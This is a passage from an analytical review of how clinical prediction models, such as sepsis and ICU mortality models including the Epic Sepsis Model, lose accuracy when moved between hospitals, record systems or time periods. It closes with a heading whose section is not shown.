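| Keeping a quarter spread over the 48 hours, instead of a random quarter | −0.007 | −0.043 |
| Deleting the last 12 hours, instead of as many measurements at random | +0.007 | +0.032 |

The number of measurements is the same within each row, so only their timing differs. The model with observation features was roughly five times as sensitive to timing. The effect is also large, since a change of 0.043 is about three times the gain from trajectories over the latest values. Keeping the most recent quarter instead of a random quarter also helped R3, but not R2.

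Keeping a random quarter of the readings does so much damage because it creates long gaps. For example, if a nurse records heart rate hourly, keeping every fourth reading leaves one every four hours, which is sparse but regular. Keeping each reading with a probability of one in four leaves about 18% of patients with none in the last six hours. In the training data, a six-hour gap in an ICU patient's heart rate was probably rare and may have meant something specific, such as that the patient was about to leave the unit. The model applies whatever it learned about such gaps to patients whose readings a program deleted.

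Pike's experiment deletes three quarters of the readings at random, which is unlike a real change of practice. Staff who have to cut back will probably keep testing the patients who worry them, so each remaining measurement becomes a stronger sign of concern, whereas random deletion weakens that link. Deletion does not imitate a new protocol that requires a test for everybody, either. It also removes physiological information, such as blood pressure values, that the model could otherwise use. The experiment shows how much the predictions depend on the timing of measurements, but it does not estimate how much accuracy a model would lose after an actual change of routine.

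### Retraining, recalibration and blending

Pike then tested how much a hospital could recover by adapting the model. The next table again gives the change in log loss from adding observation features to trajectories, for models trained on some eICU hospitals and tested on others.

| eICU records in the test | No adaptation | Recalibrated | Retrained on equally sparse records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
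| Complete | −0.00402 | – | – |
| Half the measurements kept | −0.00067 | −0.00228 | −0.00375 |
| A quarter kept | +0.00497 | −0.00021 | −0.00413 |
| Last 12 hours deleted | +0.01795 | +0.00778 | – |

Without retraining, observation features stopped helping once half the measurements were deleted, and they made predictions worse when more were deleted. Retraining on records with the same proportion deleted restored the full benefit. The sparse records therefore still contained useful information about how staff had watched the patient, but the original model had used it incorrectly. Retraining also made the R3 model worse on complete records, by 0.01753 when it was retrained with a quarter of the measurements and by 0.00354 when it was retrained with half.

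Recalibration is cheaper. It leaves the model alone and adjusts only its output:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

For recalibration, a hospital needs only enough local patients with known outcomes to estimate a and b. Recalibration does not change how the model ranks patients, so it can recover only the performance lost through poor calibration. With half the measurements kept, poor calibration accounted for a good part of the loss. With the last 12 hours deleted, R3 was still clearly worse than R2 after recalibration, presumably because the model ranked patients less accurately.

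Pike went back to the Boston models and blended the predictions of R2 and R3, using 10,909 other eICU patients to decide how much weight each model should get. The blend had a lower log loss than a recalibrated R3 by 0.00301 on complete records, 0.00638 with half the measurements and 0.00929 with a quarter. The weight on R3 fell from 0.498 to 0.257 to 0.091 as the records became sparser, so with a quarter of the measurements the blend relied almost entirely on trajectories. The blend was compared only with R3, so most of its gain on sparse records may come from relying on R2. The 10,909 patients also came largely from the same hospitals as the test patients, whereas a hospital that had just bought a model would have to collect its own outcomes before it could set the weights.

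### Sepsis deaths and kidney injury

In 2026, Yamamoto and colleagues predicted deaths from sepsis in MIMIC-IV and eICU, and Zou and colleagues predicted acute kidney injury in intensive care. According to Pike, Yamamoto and colleagues found that observation features made a model transfer less well, while Zou and colleagues found that these features added little beyond the patient's trajectory.

All four experiments suggest caution about observation features, but their results differ on how much harm these features do. In the 2021 study, flags made the Boston models worse in 22 of 24 comparisons in Memphis, and Yamamoto and colleagues also found harm. Pike found no clear effect on average across 204 hospitals. These results may be compatible, because R3 was worse than R2 at about half of Pike's hospitals, so an experiment with a single destination, like the one in Memphis, could find either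 harm or benefit. The 2021 models also had no trajectories, so the flags had more influence on their predictions and could mislead them more.

The results on kidney injury are easier to reconcile with Pike's. Even in Boston, where observation features clearly helped, they raised the AUROC only from 0.870 to 0.876. In the MIMIC-IV comparison of ordering patterns and values, adding orders also improved the prediction of kidney injury by 0.006. Whether this counts as a benefit is partly a matter of judgment, but it seems a small improvement from inputs that made the model much more sensitive to the timing of measurements.

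The four studies are also not fully independent. The 2021 researchers and Pike trained on overlapping sets of patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, from the same years and the same bedside system, and MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital. If that hospital has unusual habits, such as testing lactate in most of its ICU patients, they affect the results of at least three of the four studies. Pike's models trained on eICU are the main evidence that does not begin with that hospital's data.

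Pike proposes comparing hospitals whose monitoring practices are known to differ, to help identify which habits matter. Records from one hospital before and after it changes a single rule on a known date would allow an even closer comparison. A shortage of blood culture bottles caused such a change at Virginia Commonwealth University's health system. Researchers could train models on records from before the change, with and without observation features, and test them on records from the following weeks.

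## Tests of complete models at other hospitals and after system changes

A hospital that buys a prediction model mostly wants to know how well the whole model will work on its own patients. Researchers have tested this for more than sixty years by running a finished model on records from another hospital, or from the same hospital some years later, and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

### Computer diagnosis in the 1960s and 1970s

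Homer Warner's program of 1961 diagnosed congenital heart disease, the heart defects that people are born with. Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, drew up a table of 50 findings and 33 diagnoses, one of which was a normal heart. Each cell gave the probability that a patient with that diagnosis would have that finding, such as blue skin or a certain murmur. They took these probabilities from published studies, from 1,035 patients referred to their own laboratory and, for rare defects, from their own estimates. The program combined them using Bayes' rule:

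P(diagnosis | findings) = P(diagnosis) × P(finding 1 | diagnosis) × P(finding 2 | diagnosis) × … ÷ D

D is the sum of the same product over all 33 diagnoses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the patient lacked a finding, the program used one minus its probability.

A finding depends on whether anyone looked for it as well as on the disease, so the probability of a symptom in a given disease may differ between laboratories. Warner and colleagues expected the frequency of each defect to differ between populations, but thought that the probability of a symptom in a given disease "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next".

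Children with some heart defects squat to catch their breath. In Warner's table, 40% of patients with one such defect squat, compared with 1% of those with normal hearts. Squatting therefore multiplies the odds of the defect versus a normal heart by 40, and not squatting multiplies them by 0.60/0.99, or 0.61. Suppose that doctors at another clinic ask about squatting in only half of their patients, chosen at random. They would record it in 20% of patients with the defect and 0.5% of those with normal hearts. A record of squatting would still multiply the odds by 40, but a blank should now multiply them by 0.80/0.995, or 0.80. Warner's program would use 0.61 for a blank, which overstates the evidence for a normal heart, and such errors could build up over dozens of findings.

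In *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) reported that their program was as accurate as an experienced specialist, but it later failed on patients from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall, whom Lasko and colleagues credit with the three-site follow-up, blamed variation in the numbers that Warner had expected to stay constant. About ten years later, Alvan Feinstein argued that probabilistic diagnosis could not work because sites differed in how accurately they made clinical observations and even in how they defined them. Tim de Dombal had doubts in 1981 because large surveys showed that how often diseases occurred and how they presented varied greatly from place to place.

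Some differences in accuracy in this period had causes other than the hospital. Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 58 systems and found that those using Bayes' rule were right in 57% to 100% of cases. They attributed most of this range to the number and type of diseases. The program that scored 57% had to distinguish four lung conditions, while one that scored 100% had to distinguish only two bowel diseases. They also describe a program that was right in 91.1% of cases when its probabilities came from medical records, but in 82.2% when they came from doctors' estimates. Using records gave better results, but it also tied the program to the place where those records were counted.

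### One hospital, two record systems

Comparing two periods at one hospital avoids some of the differences between sites, since the hospital still serves much the same area. In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston replaced CareVue, its bedside record system, with MetaVision. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied how this change affected prediction models. MIMIC's curators hide the real dates of care, so most researchers had mixed patients from all years in their training and test sets. Nestor and colleagues got permission to use the actual years.

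The study used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 first ICU stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care, or stay there for more than three days. The inputs were seven demographic features and 181 laboratory results and vital signs. For each measurement, the models received the latest value, a flag for whether staff had taken it in that hour, and the time since they last took it.

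The new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, was item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. For a model trained on the old codes, the heart rate column would be empty for every patient after the switch, as if no one had measured it. The flag and the time since the last reading would be wrong for the same reason.

Nestor and colleagues tried this raw form of the data and a version in which they used clinical knowledge to group the 181 codes into 68 concepts. The grouping merged the two heart rate codes, as well as different ways of measuring the same thing, such as blood sugar from a finger prick and from a laboratory sample. They retrained the models every year on all earlier data. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC for predicting death between the first test year, 2003, and any later year.

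| Model | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network designed for records with gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Both columns cover the same patients, staff and measuring habits, so the difference comes from how the data were coded. For the random forest, grouping removed about four fifths of the fall. The rest could reflect changes in patients or care, but it also includes chance, because the table reports the worst of nine years and each year had fewer than 2,000 stays on average.

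Yearly retraining did not repair the models quickly, because nearly all the training data just after the switch still had the old codes. GRU-D began to recover once it had about two years of new data, but most of the other models did not recover quickly. Automatic ways of combining the codes worked less well than grouping them by hand. For example, matching codes by their written descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not help the other two models.

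Mixing data from different years, as is usual, hid much of this decline. With raw codes, Nestor and colleagues' random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when they ignored the dates, but averaged 0.76 when they tested it only on later years. With grouped codes, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

Pike's models, which used matched variables, still benefited from observation features after this switch, so the switch probably changed the names of the measurements much more than the nurses' habits. A new record system can make a model fail even when care stays the same, and carefully mapping the codes can prevent most of the loss in performance.

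### A decade of sepsis prediction

Changes in care are harder to correct for. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues, a team of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a journalist at the health news outlet STAT, looked for their effects on sepsis prediction. They trained models on Beth Israel Deaconess patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict the onset of sepsis six hours ahead from up to 24 hours of data, then tested them on patients up to 2019 without retraining.

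The study used replicas of commercial models, built from published lists of inputs, because the originals were not available to the researchers. One list, from Epic, a large vendor of health record software, had more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, medication and diagnoses of chronic illness. The other, from a company called Dascena, had only age and six vital signs. The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs.

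| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, Dascena's inputs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
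| Logistic regression, Dascena's inputs | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs ended up barely better than guessing. The main cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a newer edition of the standard list of diagnosis codes. The models had been trained only on ICD-9 codes, so a patient's diabetes, for example, no longer showed up in their inputs. When the researchers retrained the network without the diagnoses, its performance fell by 0.045 over the decade instead of 0.204.

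That explanation does not cover the logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. The researchers found another possible cause in how the hospital tested for infection. Staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of an ICU stay, with most of the drop between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Between the first and last periods, screening swabs for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell by 86% and blood cultures by 16%, while urine samples rose by 6%.

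The definition of sepsis depends on testing. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient has sepsis if an organ failure score rises by at least two points around the time that doctors suspect an infection. Researchers working from records infer when doctors suspected an infection from orders for antibiotics and microbiology samples. If staff take the samples later, sepsis can seem to begin later in the same patient. The average recorded onset moved from 9 hours into the ICU stay to 12 hours. A change in ordering therefore altered the outcome that the models had to predict, as well as some of their inputs.

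Even in this case, a change in the patients may be part of the cause. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital had acquired or joined with several others, which changed the mix of patients and may have changed how staff took samples. The results don't show how Epic's or Dascena's own products performed, and a hospital could have limited the losses by retraining the models.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, studied the same hospital over the same years, with different models and four outcomes. Sepsis prediction worsened the most, with AUROC falling by up to 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). They estimated that among 100 ICU patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, an old model would miss one more of those 11 in 2017–2019 than it did when it was new. Their models also used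 diagnosis codes from earlier visits, so the switch to ICD-10 may have contributed to the decline.

Training on all the data from 2008 to 2016 recovered up to 0.049 of AUROC, but the AUROC was still up to 0.071 lower than that of models trained on 2017–2019 patients. Performance declined less over time for predictions of death and the need for a ventilator than for predictions of sepsis and a long stay.

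### From one intensive care unit to another

Hospitals in the eICU database share a data format and belong to the same remote monitoring programme, which removes many differences in coding. Singh and colleagues took the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays, trained a model at each one to predict death in hospital, and tested it at the others. Each model used age, whether the patient had come for planned surgery, and the worst values of 12 physiological measurements from the first day. When a model moved to another hospital, the median change in AUROC was −0.018. The middle half of the changes ran from −0.065 to +0.032, so AUROC rose in more than a quarter of the transfers.

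Some of that spread is due to chance. Each hospital contributed 1,631 stays, and the home score came from the tenth that the researchers held out of training, which would typically include around ten deaths. Calibration worsened more consistently. The researchers measured it with the calibration slope, which is 1 if predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 if high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The median slope at new hospitals was 0.853.

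Models lost more performance when they were moved between countries. In *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) used MIMIC-IV and eICU from the United States, HiRID from Switzerland and AUMCdb from Amsterdam, which together had 311,400 stays after exclusions. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis in each database and tested them in the other three. The largest loss, 0.210, occurred when a kidney injury model trained in Amsterdam was tested on eICU patients. Models moved between the two American databases tended to do better.

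Their sepsis results show why a score at a new hospital is hard to interpret without a second one. A model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 at home and 0.769 in MIMIC, so it seemed to improve. But a model trained on MIMIC itself reached 0.824 there. The change can be split into two parts:

change after the move = (local model at new site − original model at home) + (original model at new site − local model at new site)

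+0.020 = (0.824 − 0.749) + (0.769 − 0.824) = +0.075 − 0.055

The first part reflects how much easier sepsis was to predict in MIMIC than in eICU, and the second reflects how much performance the eICU model lost because it was trained elsewhere. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for this comparison wherever there is enough data. The second part includes every difference in the relation between inputs and outcome, and some of the local model's advantage may come from having learned local routines, so it isn't a measure of workflow.

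*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) tested a sepsis model from Boston, without retraining, on 40,132 admissions to eight ICUs at the Charité hospital in Berlin between 2012 and 2021. When the neural network predicted every hour whether sepsis would begin within six hours, its AUROC was 0.84 in the Boston data (MIMIC-IV) and 0.67 in Berlin. When the researchers scored only one prediction per patient, six hours before onset, its AUROC in Berlin was 0.61. A difference of 0.06 between two published AUROCs could therefore come entirely from the scoring method.

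### Models pretrained on whole records

All of these models learned one task at a time from labelled examples. A health record foundation model is a large model that researchers pretrain on many patients' records without outcome labels, then adapt to specific predictions. During pretraining, the model often learns to predict the next entry in a record from the earlier ones. Researchers hope that a large medical centre could share such a model with hospitals that lack the data or computers to build one.

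There are theoretical reasons to doubt that training a model to predict the next entry in a record avoids the problem of local routine. The next entry is often something the staff chose to do, such as repeating a blood test, so a model that predicts it well has learned what staff at that hospital tend to do.

*A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six foundation models on 14 prediction tasks, using records of more than 6 million patients at Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. To test transfer, the researchers took a public model pretrained at Stanford and ran it unchanged on Columbia's patients. The model turned each patient's history into a list of numbers, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict Columbia patients' outcomes from those numbers. They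 did the same with a model of the same design that they had pretrained at Columbia.

The Stanford version did consistently worse than both the Columbia version and the best conventional model, which used simple summaries of the record such as event counts. Because the logistic regression was trained on local outcomes, it could adjust for differences in how common each outcome was. So the loss must come from the unchanged part of the model, which either missed useful information in Columbia's records or represented it badly.

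Jeanselme and colleagues cite an average of 118.4 distinct events per patient per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford as evidence that the two hospitals' records differ. According to their appendix, these figures count days with at least one entry, regardless of the number of entries. The hospitals compare differently on the other averages.

| Average per patient per year | Columbia | Stanford |
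| --- | --- | --- |
| Days with any entry | 118.4 | 28.6 |
| Diagnoses | 98.9 | 57.4 |
| Medications | 84.3 | 133.2 |
| Procedures | 45.8 | 85.6 |
| Laboratory tests | 817.0 | 1,717.5 |

Stanford's patients had entries on a quarter as many days as Columbia's but had twice as many laboratory tests, so Columbia did not record more of everything.

The averages also do not describe a typical patient, since few people have contact with a hospital on 118 days a year. The researchers divided each patient's number of days with entries by the length of time they had observed the patient, so a short, busy record would produce a very high rate. Columbia had more patients than Stanford at both extremes. The Stanford figures come from a public sample of 6,739 patients, which may differ from the records used in pretraining.

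The transfer test covered one model and one destination. That model was not among the strongest, even when pretrained locally. With plenty of labelled data, the version pretrained at Columbia had an AUROC of 0.882 for death in hospital, compared with 0.914 for the best conventional model and 0.941 for MOTOR, the best foundation model. The researchers could not test the public version of MOTOR because they lacked information about the units of the laboratory results in its original training data.

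### Boston to Chicago

Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, pretrained a model on MIMIC-IV hospital stays from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on stays at the University of Chicago Medical Center between 2020 and 2022. The model used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict death in hospital, a stay of about a week or more, and whether a patient who had not yet needed intensive care or a ventilator would need it later.

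The table gives the model's AUROC with and without fine-tuning (continued training on labelled examples of the outcome).

| Test patients and training | Death | Long stay | Later ICU admission | Later ventilation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, no fine-tuning | 0.902 | 0.783 | 0.795 | 0.853 |
| Chicago, no fine-tuning | 0.878 | 0.651 | 0.529 | 0.610 |
| Chicago, fine-tuned on Boston data | 0.914 | 0.750 | 0.615 | 0.675 |
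| Chicago, fine-tuned on Boston and then Chicago data | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.808 |

In the first two rows, a logistic regression trained on Boston patients made the predictions from the model's representation of each record. Predictions of death transferred well, but predictions of ICU admission were little better than guessing. Burkhart and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because death is a distinct event that every hospital documents, whereas ICU admission depends on local policies, free beds, and how hospitals rationed care during the pandemic.

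The amount of data per patient also differed. The researchers divided each record into small units called tokens, with two tokens for each laboratory result. The first day of a stay averaged 97 tokens for the Boston test patients and 405 for the Chicago ones. In Boston, the records that a separate program marked as outliers stood out mainly for their length. They averaged 467 tokens, and in 87% of them the patient was in intensive care within a day. In Chicago, even the records that this program classed as normal averaged 352 tokens.

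This is probably because MIMIC-IV includes detailed bedside charting mainly for ICU patients, while the Chicago data also include vital signs from ordinary wards. If so, a long record was a sign of intensive care in MIMIC-IV but of an ordinary stay in the Chicago data. The difference would come from how people assembled the databases, since Boston's ward nurses surely took blood pressure too. In COVID-19 records, Sidky and colleagues found a similar gap between what hospitals did and what a database contains, with some contributors' data seeming to include no temperatures.

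### Local data and pooled training

Fine-tuning on a small amount of local data recovered much of the performance lost in Chicago. The last row of the table shows the results of fine-tuning on 5% of the Chicago patients, who had 6,997 stays, with another 5% used to choose the settings. This raised the AUROC for later ICU admission from 0.615 to 0.766. The gain is more striking because the patients used for fine-tuning were first admitted in the first five weeks of the pandemic, while the test patients came from the following two years.

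The same step slightly lowered the scores for death and long stay. The Chicago training data included only about 150 deaths, too few to add much to what the model had learned from the Boston data. Local data seem to help most where local decisions shape the outcome.

Burkhart and colleagues cite a 2024 multi-centre paper by Lin Lawrence Guo and others as evidence that extra training can adapt a shared foundation model to new sites. This is compatible with the Stanford model's poor result at Columbia, where researchers deliberately left the model unchanged to test whether a hospital could do without local pretraining. The Columbia benchmark also supports part of the case for foundation models, since the best locally pretrained ones beat conventional models on most tasks when only a few labelled patients were available, though not for rare diseases.

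Fine-tuning may not be the best use of local data, however. *Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift* compares several strategies on 216,536 stays from HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Fine-tuning did worse than retraining, training on merged data from both hospitals, and domain adaptation, which trains a model to represent patients from the two hospitals in similar ways. Retraining and merging did best with fewer than 8,000 or more than 32,000 local stays, and domain adaptation did best in between. The differences could be small, as in one comparison where the AUROC was 0.720 for domain adaptation, 0.719 for retraining and 0.712 for merging. These findings are consistent with the Chicago result, since fine-tuning can be much better than no adaptation and still do worse than the alternatives.

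A hospital with no usable data of its own needs a model that works without local training. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models on three of their four databases and tested them on the fourth. The pooled models were often about as good as the best model from a single database. This is useful because a hospital would not know in advance which single-database model was best. For sepsis in MIMIC, the pooled model had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.769 for the eICU model and 0.824 for the model trained on MIMIC itself.

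Kidney injury in HiRID was an exception, where the pooled model reached only 0.683 and a local model reached 0.826. Pooled models also often overestimated risk. Five training methods that reward patterns common to all the training databases did not consistently improve results, and Guo and colleagues found something similar when they tried such methods on different periods at one hospital.

Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that pooling works because a larger collection of hospitals is more likely to include one that resembles the new hospital. This would explain why other researchers found that models lost almost no performance when moved between regions of the United States within eICU, which already covers 208 hospitals. Pike gave a different reason, that habits peculiar to one hospital have little influence on a model trained on many.

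At a hospital unlike any in the training data, the model should fail if it works by resemblance but still do fairly well if it has mostly learned patterns that hold everywhere. The result for HiRID, which stores automatic readings from bedside monitors every two minutes, seems to fit the first explanation better, but one exception with three training databases isn't enough to decide between them.

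### Why the loss does not reveal its cause

The loss of 0.210 between Amsterdam and eICU may reflect several differences at once. About 72% of the Amsterdam admissions were surgical, compared with 19% in eICU, so the patients had different illnesses. The median ICU stay was 24 hours in Amsterdam and 42 in eICU. Staff also recorded different things because the two databases come from different software in different countries.

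The outcome may have differed as well. In the data for this task, 18.6% of Amsterdam stays included kidney injury, compared with 37.9% in eICU. Some of this gap could reflect a real difference in how often kidney injury occurred, but a hospital that repeats creatinine tests more often will also find more of it. The same ordering habit can therefore change the inputs, the label and the apparent prevalence of the disease, and the AUROC does not separate these effects.

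Berlin's records had no microbiology results, so the researchers had to define suspected infection as at least three days of antibiotics. The Boston model was trained to predict a label that also required a microbiology sample, so some of its errors in Berlin may come from the different definitions of sepsis. Lasko and colleagues make the same point about Epic's sepsis model, which lost accuracy in an outside test partly because the testers defined sepsis more carefully.

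Local fine-tuning also doesn't show why a model performs worse at a new hospital, because it adjusts the model to new patients, codes and routines together. In Chicago, it recovered most of the performance lost in predicting ICU admission. The Chicago records therefore contained the necessary information, but we still can't tell whether the model had to learn about Chicago's patients, its triage rules or the longer records.

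The clearest evidence of causes in this research comes from the two studies that changed one part of the data and kept the patients the same. Nestor and colleagues grouped the codes, and Yang, Karstens and colleagues removed the diagnoses. Both found that a change in coding caused most of the largest losses in performance. Researchers could examine ordering routines in the same way. The Boston model tested in Berlin had a missing-value flag for each of its 52 inputs, and the Berlin researchers acknowledge that such flags may encode local practice. Testing versions with and without the flags on the same Berlin patients would show how much of the fall from 0.84 to 0.67 the flags caused.

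## Evidence from models used in patient care

Commercial sepsis models run inside hospitals' record systems, where they score patients during the stay and alert staff. Yang, Karstens and colleagues could only imitate such models, but researchers at hospitals that use them have studied the real scores. Most of this work concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic trained the first version, a logistic regression, on pooled data from three healthcare organizations. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

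### Michigan and a nine-hospital network

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested this version at the University of Michigan's health system, which had not contributed training data. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of the 38,455 hospital stays studied between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

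Doctors often gave timely antibiotics without the model's help. They did so for 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Alerts can't explain this, because the researchers excluded stays in which staff could have received one.

The first version also performed unevenly within a single hospital network. Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked US hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's results from Lyons and colleagues for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

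| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. This explanation concerns patients rather than routines, and the table supports it only partly. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is −0.80 across the nine hospitals but weakens to −0.21 without Hospitals A and B. Hospital H had an ordinary sepsis rate but an AUROC of only 0.60. Its ordering habits are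 one of many possible reasons.

### When a model echoes the doctor

The first version's inputs included whether the patient had received antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 p.m. and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics. At 2:20 the model recalculates with the antibiotics as an input, and the score rises above 6. At 2:55 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. A conventional test would count the score as a warning 35 minutes in advance, although the doctor suspected sepsis 20 minutes before the score rose.

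*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) included sepsis. It counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met.

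Each patient's score was the highest the model had given up to a cut-off point. The researchers then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment, whichever came first | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

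The AUROC fell most when the researchers cut off predictions at the blood culture order (0.53) and least when they did so at the order for fluids (0.61). Doctors order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so one would expect that order to matter most. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that the researchers suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

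Part of the fall occurs simply because a model has less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues trained a basic model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. About 0.09 of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model might therefore have occurred with any model, and the remaining 0.06 or so probably reflects the Epic model's reliance on orders.

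The AUROC of 0.47 is below the 0.5 expected of a useless model, and one likely reason is the use of each patient's highest score. The median patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours, long enough for more than 250 predictions, while the median patient with sepsis met the criteria after five hours. The highest of 250 scores tends to be higher than the highest of a dozen, even if the patients are equally ill. This would lower the AUROC for both models, so 0.47 slightly understates the model's performance, but it does not affect the comparison between the models much.

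The study is strong evidence that the model's apparent accuracy depended on what doctors had already done, but weaker evidence about transfer, because all the patients came from one health system. A model that relies on doctors' orders should lose accuracy where doctors order differently, but Michigan's data alone are not enough to tell whether this explains the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

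### A different definition of sepsis

That gap may instead reflect different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the 2021 study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

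Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 findings, pointing to the choice of threshold and the lack of local tuning. The choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any single threshold. The lack of tuning could explain it if tuning includes refitting the model's weights.

Two results suggest that the definition of sepsis matters a lot. In a 2023 validation, Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version, at the top of Epic's range. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored the newer version against three definitions in the same 198,494 encounters and got a different result for each.

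| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1 | Judging the quality of hospitals' care | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The model and patients were the same in every row, so changing the definition alone can move an AUROC by 0.09. The gap between the Epic and Michigan AUROCs was 0.13 to 0.20. These figures come from different versions of the model, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but the definition could plausibly account for much of the gap.

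Differences in definition can't explain everything, because Kamran and colleagues kept the same definition throughout and the AUROC still fell from 0.87 to 0.47 as they moved the cut-off. The two explanations also overlap. If Epic's training label marked the moment when clinicians intervened, the model learned to predict clinicians' behaviour, and inputs such as antibiotics were bound to be useful.

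Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed about as well as Epic reported. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of it and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80. For the sepsis model, the pooled figure was 0.65, though this counts some patients twice because the two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods. Results for both models varied greatly between hospitals, so either average is a poor guide to how well the model will perform at a particular hospital.

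### What Epic changed

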